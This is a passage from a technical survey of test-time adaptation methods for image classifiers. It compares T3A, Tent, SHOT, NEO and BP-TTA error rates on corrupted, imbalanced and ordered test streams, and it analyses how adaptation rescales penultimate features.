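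In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested T3A and the feature-updating methods on a wider range of shifts. The table shows error rates in percent, using the online versions of Tent and SHOT. CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of images collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The row for unequal classes uses uncorrupted images. In the last row, images of the same class tend to arrive together.

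| | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 40.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 62.4 | 83.1 |
| PACS | 39.5 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 31.0 |
| OfficeHome | 39.2 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 29.1 | 38.1 | 24.2 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal classes | 5.5 | 64.5 | 62.2 | 30.0 | 9.6 |
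| CIFAR-10-C, ordered stream | 44.3 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 51.2 | 43.2 |

On corrupted images, updating the features works far better than adapting only the classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the statistics removed four times as much error as T3A, without training anything. T3A did better on Waterbirds, where the features are largely adequate but the classifier gives the background too much weight. T3A also did much less harm than recomputing the statistics when the classes were unequal in size or the test examples arrived sorted by class.

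The scores for Tent and SHOT are optimistic because Zhao and colleagues used target labels to choose the learning rate and the number of gradient steps. They note that this unrealistic help may be the only reason both methods improve results on Waterbirds. The comparison also depends on the network. On PACS, SHOT is 13 points better than T3A in Zhao and colleagues' test, where the unadapted error was 39.5%, but slightly worse in Iwasawa and Matsuo's test, where it was 16%.

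Resetting the network after each batch reduced SHOT's error on data with unbalanced classes from 30.0% to 7.3%, so most of the harm came from accumulated updates. Resetting didn't help Tent, whose error was still 63.3%, because each unbalanced batch still distorts the normalization statistics.

Methods that train on unlabeled target data can lose much of their accuracy when their settings are poor. With a learning rate of 0.005, Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise fell from 73.3% with one step per batch to 33.7% with five. Even when Zhao and colleagues used target labels to pick the best number of steps for SHOT on each batch, accuracy dropped quickly after rising for the first few batches, because the network had fitted the early batches too closely.

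In another experiment, they deliberately made the classifier faulty by freezing a well-trained feature extractor and fitting a new linear classifier to data with very unequal classes. They then tested the network on CIFAR-10-C. The error was 12.6% when the target had the same class proportions as the classifier's training data and 76.1% when all classes were equally common, so most of the error in the second case must be due to the classifier. T3A reduced the 76.1% error only to 74.8%, while SHOT reduced it to 67.4% and Tent raised it to 80.1%. Even when the classifier is known to be at fault, then, a classifier-only method may not work without labels. If the classifier hardly ever predicts some classes, T3A has almost no features to build their templates from.

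### What adaptation does to the penultimate features

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared the features of clean CIFAR-10 images with those of images containing Gaussian noise, before and after adaptation. Before adaptation, the average cosine similarity was 0.69 between the clean and noisy class means and 0.75 between the covariance matrices. Recomputing the normalization statistics raised these to 0.99 and 0.97, and Tent gave nearly the same result, so the shift after adaptation was close to a simple rescaling of the features.

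This matters for the classifier too. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed features with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier with weights w and its threshold at zero then has accuracy

Φ( w·μ / √(w·Σw) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the shift multiplies the means by a and the standard deviations by r, the expression inside the brackets is multiplied by a/r for every w. The best w on the source is therefore still the best on the target, and the classifier gap is zero. Any remaining error comes from classes that overlap more than before.

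For the noisy images, Kim and colleagues estimated a/r at about 0.75 from the features. In the two-class model, that ratio would lower a classifier's accuracy from 95% on the source to about 89% on the target. The estimate is close to the ratio of 0.76 measured from how accuracy changed across their networks.

Class means can swap places and still have high cosine similarity with their old positions, because all classes can share a large common component. For example, if one class mean moves from (10, 1) to (10, −1) and the other moves the opposite way, each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its old position. The agreement between the predicted and measured ratios makes such a swap unlikely here. Refitting the classifier with target labels on the adapted features would test this more directly.

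The regularity also helps with choosing settings. After adaptation, networks with higher source accuracy reliably had higher target accuracy, so Kim and colleagues chose Tent's settings by source accuracy, which requires labelled source data. On CIFAR-10-C, target accuracy with the chosen settings was within 0.4 points of the best on average. On ImageNet-C, the average shortfall was 4.0 points, and it was 9.7 points when they varied only the learning rate.

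With T3A, the relationship between source and target accuracy was weaker. Kim and colleagues suggest misaligned features may be the reason. T3A never changes z, so it leaves any misalignment in place. But the networks in that test also had no batch normalization, so the cause is uncertain.

### Transformers without batch normalization

Vision transformers usually have no batch statistics to recompute. Murphy and colleagues compared eight methods on a ViT-Base network, adapting on only 512 images at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of them. Surgeon trains selected layers, and FOA optimizes the network with forward passes only, using a few source images. NEO, Murphy and colleagues' own method, subtracts the average target feature.

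| | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.6 | 80.4 | 59.2 | 45.4 |
| T3A | 55.2 | 80.1 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| Tent | 56.3 | 81.3 | 59.4 | 45.7 |
| Surgeon | 56.1 | 82.7 | 60.2 | 47.0 |
| FOA | 58.4 | 80.9 | 60.2 | 46.3 |
| NEO | 59.2 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 47.2 |

NEO did best on three of the four datasets. But it is equivalent to changing only the constants c, so the result does not show that the features needed changing. One corruption, reduced contrast, also accounts for nearly half of NEO's average gain on ImageNet-C.

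The test is unfavourable to T3A because, with 512 images and 1,000 classes, at least 488 templates receive no test features. NEO uses every image to estimate a single vector, and even one image raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 1.5 points.

NEO also seems surprisingly robust to class imbalance. After adapting on 50 images from a single class, it improved accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than 3 points. However, this test leaves out the class used for adaptation, whose accuracy is most likely to fall. Subtracting that class's own mean moves its features close to zero, where comparing them with the templates hardly distinguishes that class from any other.

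### Combining templates with feature updates

A method can use templates to guide changes to the features instead of replacing the classifier. BP-TTA, the method that Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested on ordered streams, does this and trains on class-balanced batches. It updates a class's template pₖ with each confidently labelled feature z by

pₖ ← α pₖ + (1 − α) z.

One loss, 1 − cos(z, p_ŷ), pulls features toward the templates, and a second keeps predictions stable when the image is altered. A slowly changing copy of the network supplies the pseudo-labels. With α = 0.3, the value for CIFAR-10-C, five new features reduce the weight of the old template to 0.2%, so the templates follow recent images closely, whereas T3A weights all stored features equally.

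The table adds other methods and a fourth dataset to the earlier results on imbalanced streams. The values are again average error in percent. DomainNet-126 contains photographs, paintings, clipart and sketches, and the network had trained on the sketches. RoTTA is an earlier method that also adapts on class-balanced batches of stored images.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 |
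|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.5 | 81.9 | 43.9 |
| Tent | 84.4 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 98.6 |
| RoTTA | 24.9 | 38.5 | 68.6 | 37.9 |
| BP-TTA | 21.8 | 36.6 | 66.8 | 37.2 |

Tent collapsed on all four streams, and SAR, which is meant to be more stable, still had 75.8% error on CIFAR-10-C. RoTTA and BP-TTA, which use balanced batches, worked on all four. BP-TTA's lead over RoTTA is between 0.7 and 3.1 points, so balancing the classes seems to matter more than adding templates. The gains shrink when conditions change often. When Huang, Zhu and colleagues split each corruption on ImageNet-C into eight segments, BP-TTA's error rose from 66.8% to 74.9%, leaving less than half of its original advantage over no adaptation.

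Huang, Zhu and colleagues also replaced BP-TTA's template loss with T3A's classifier adjustment and plotted the resulting features for brightened images. The classes overlapped more with T3A than with the template loss. But T3A does not try to separate the features, so this overlap would be expected even if T3A classified the images well. They report no accuracy for the T3A version.
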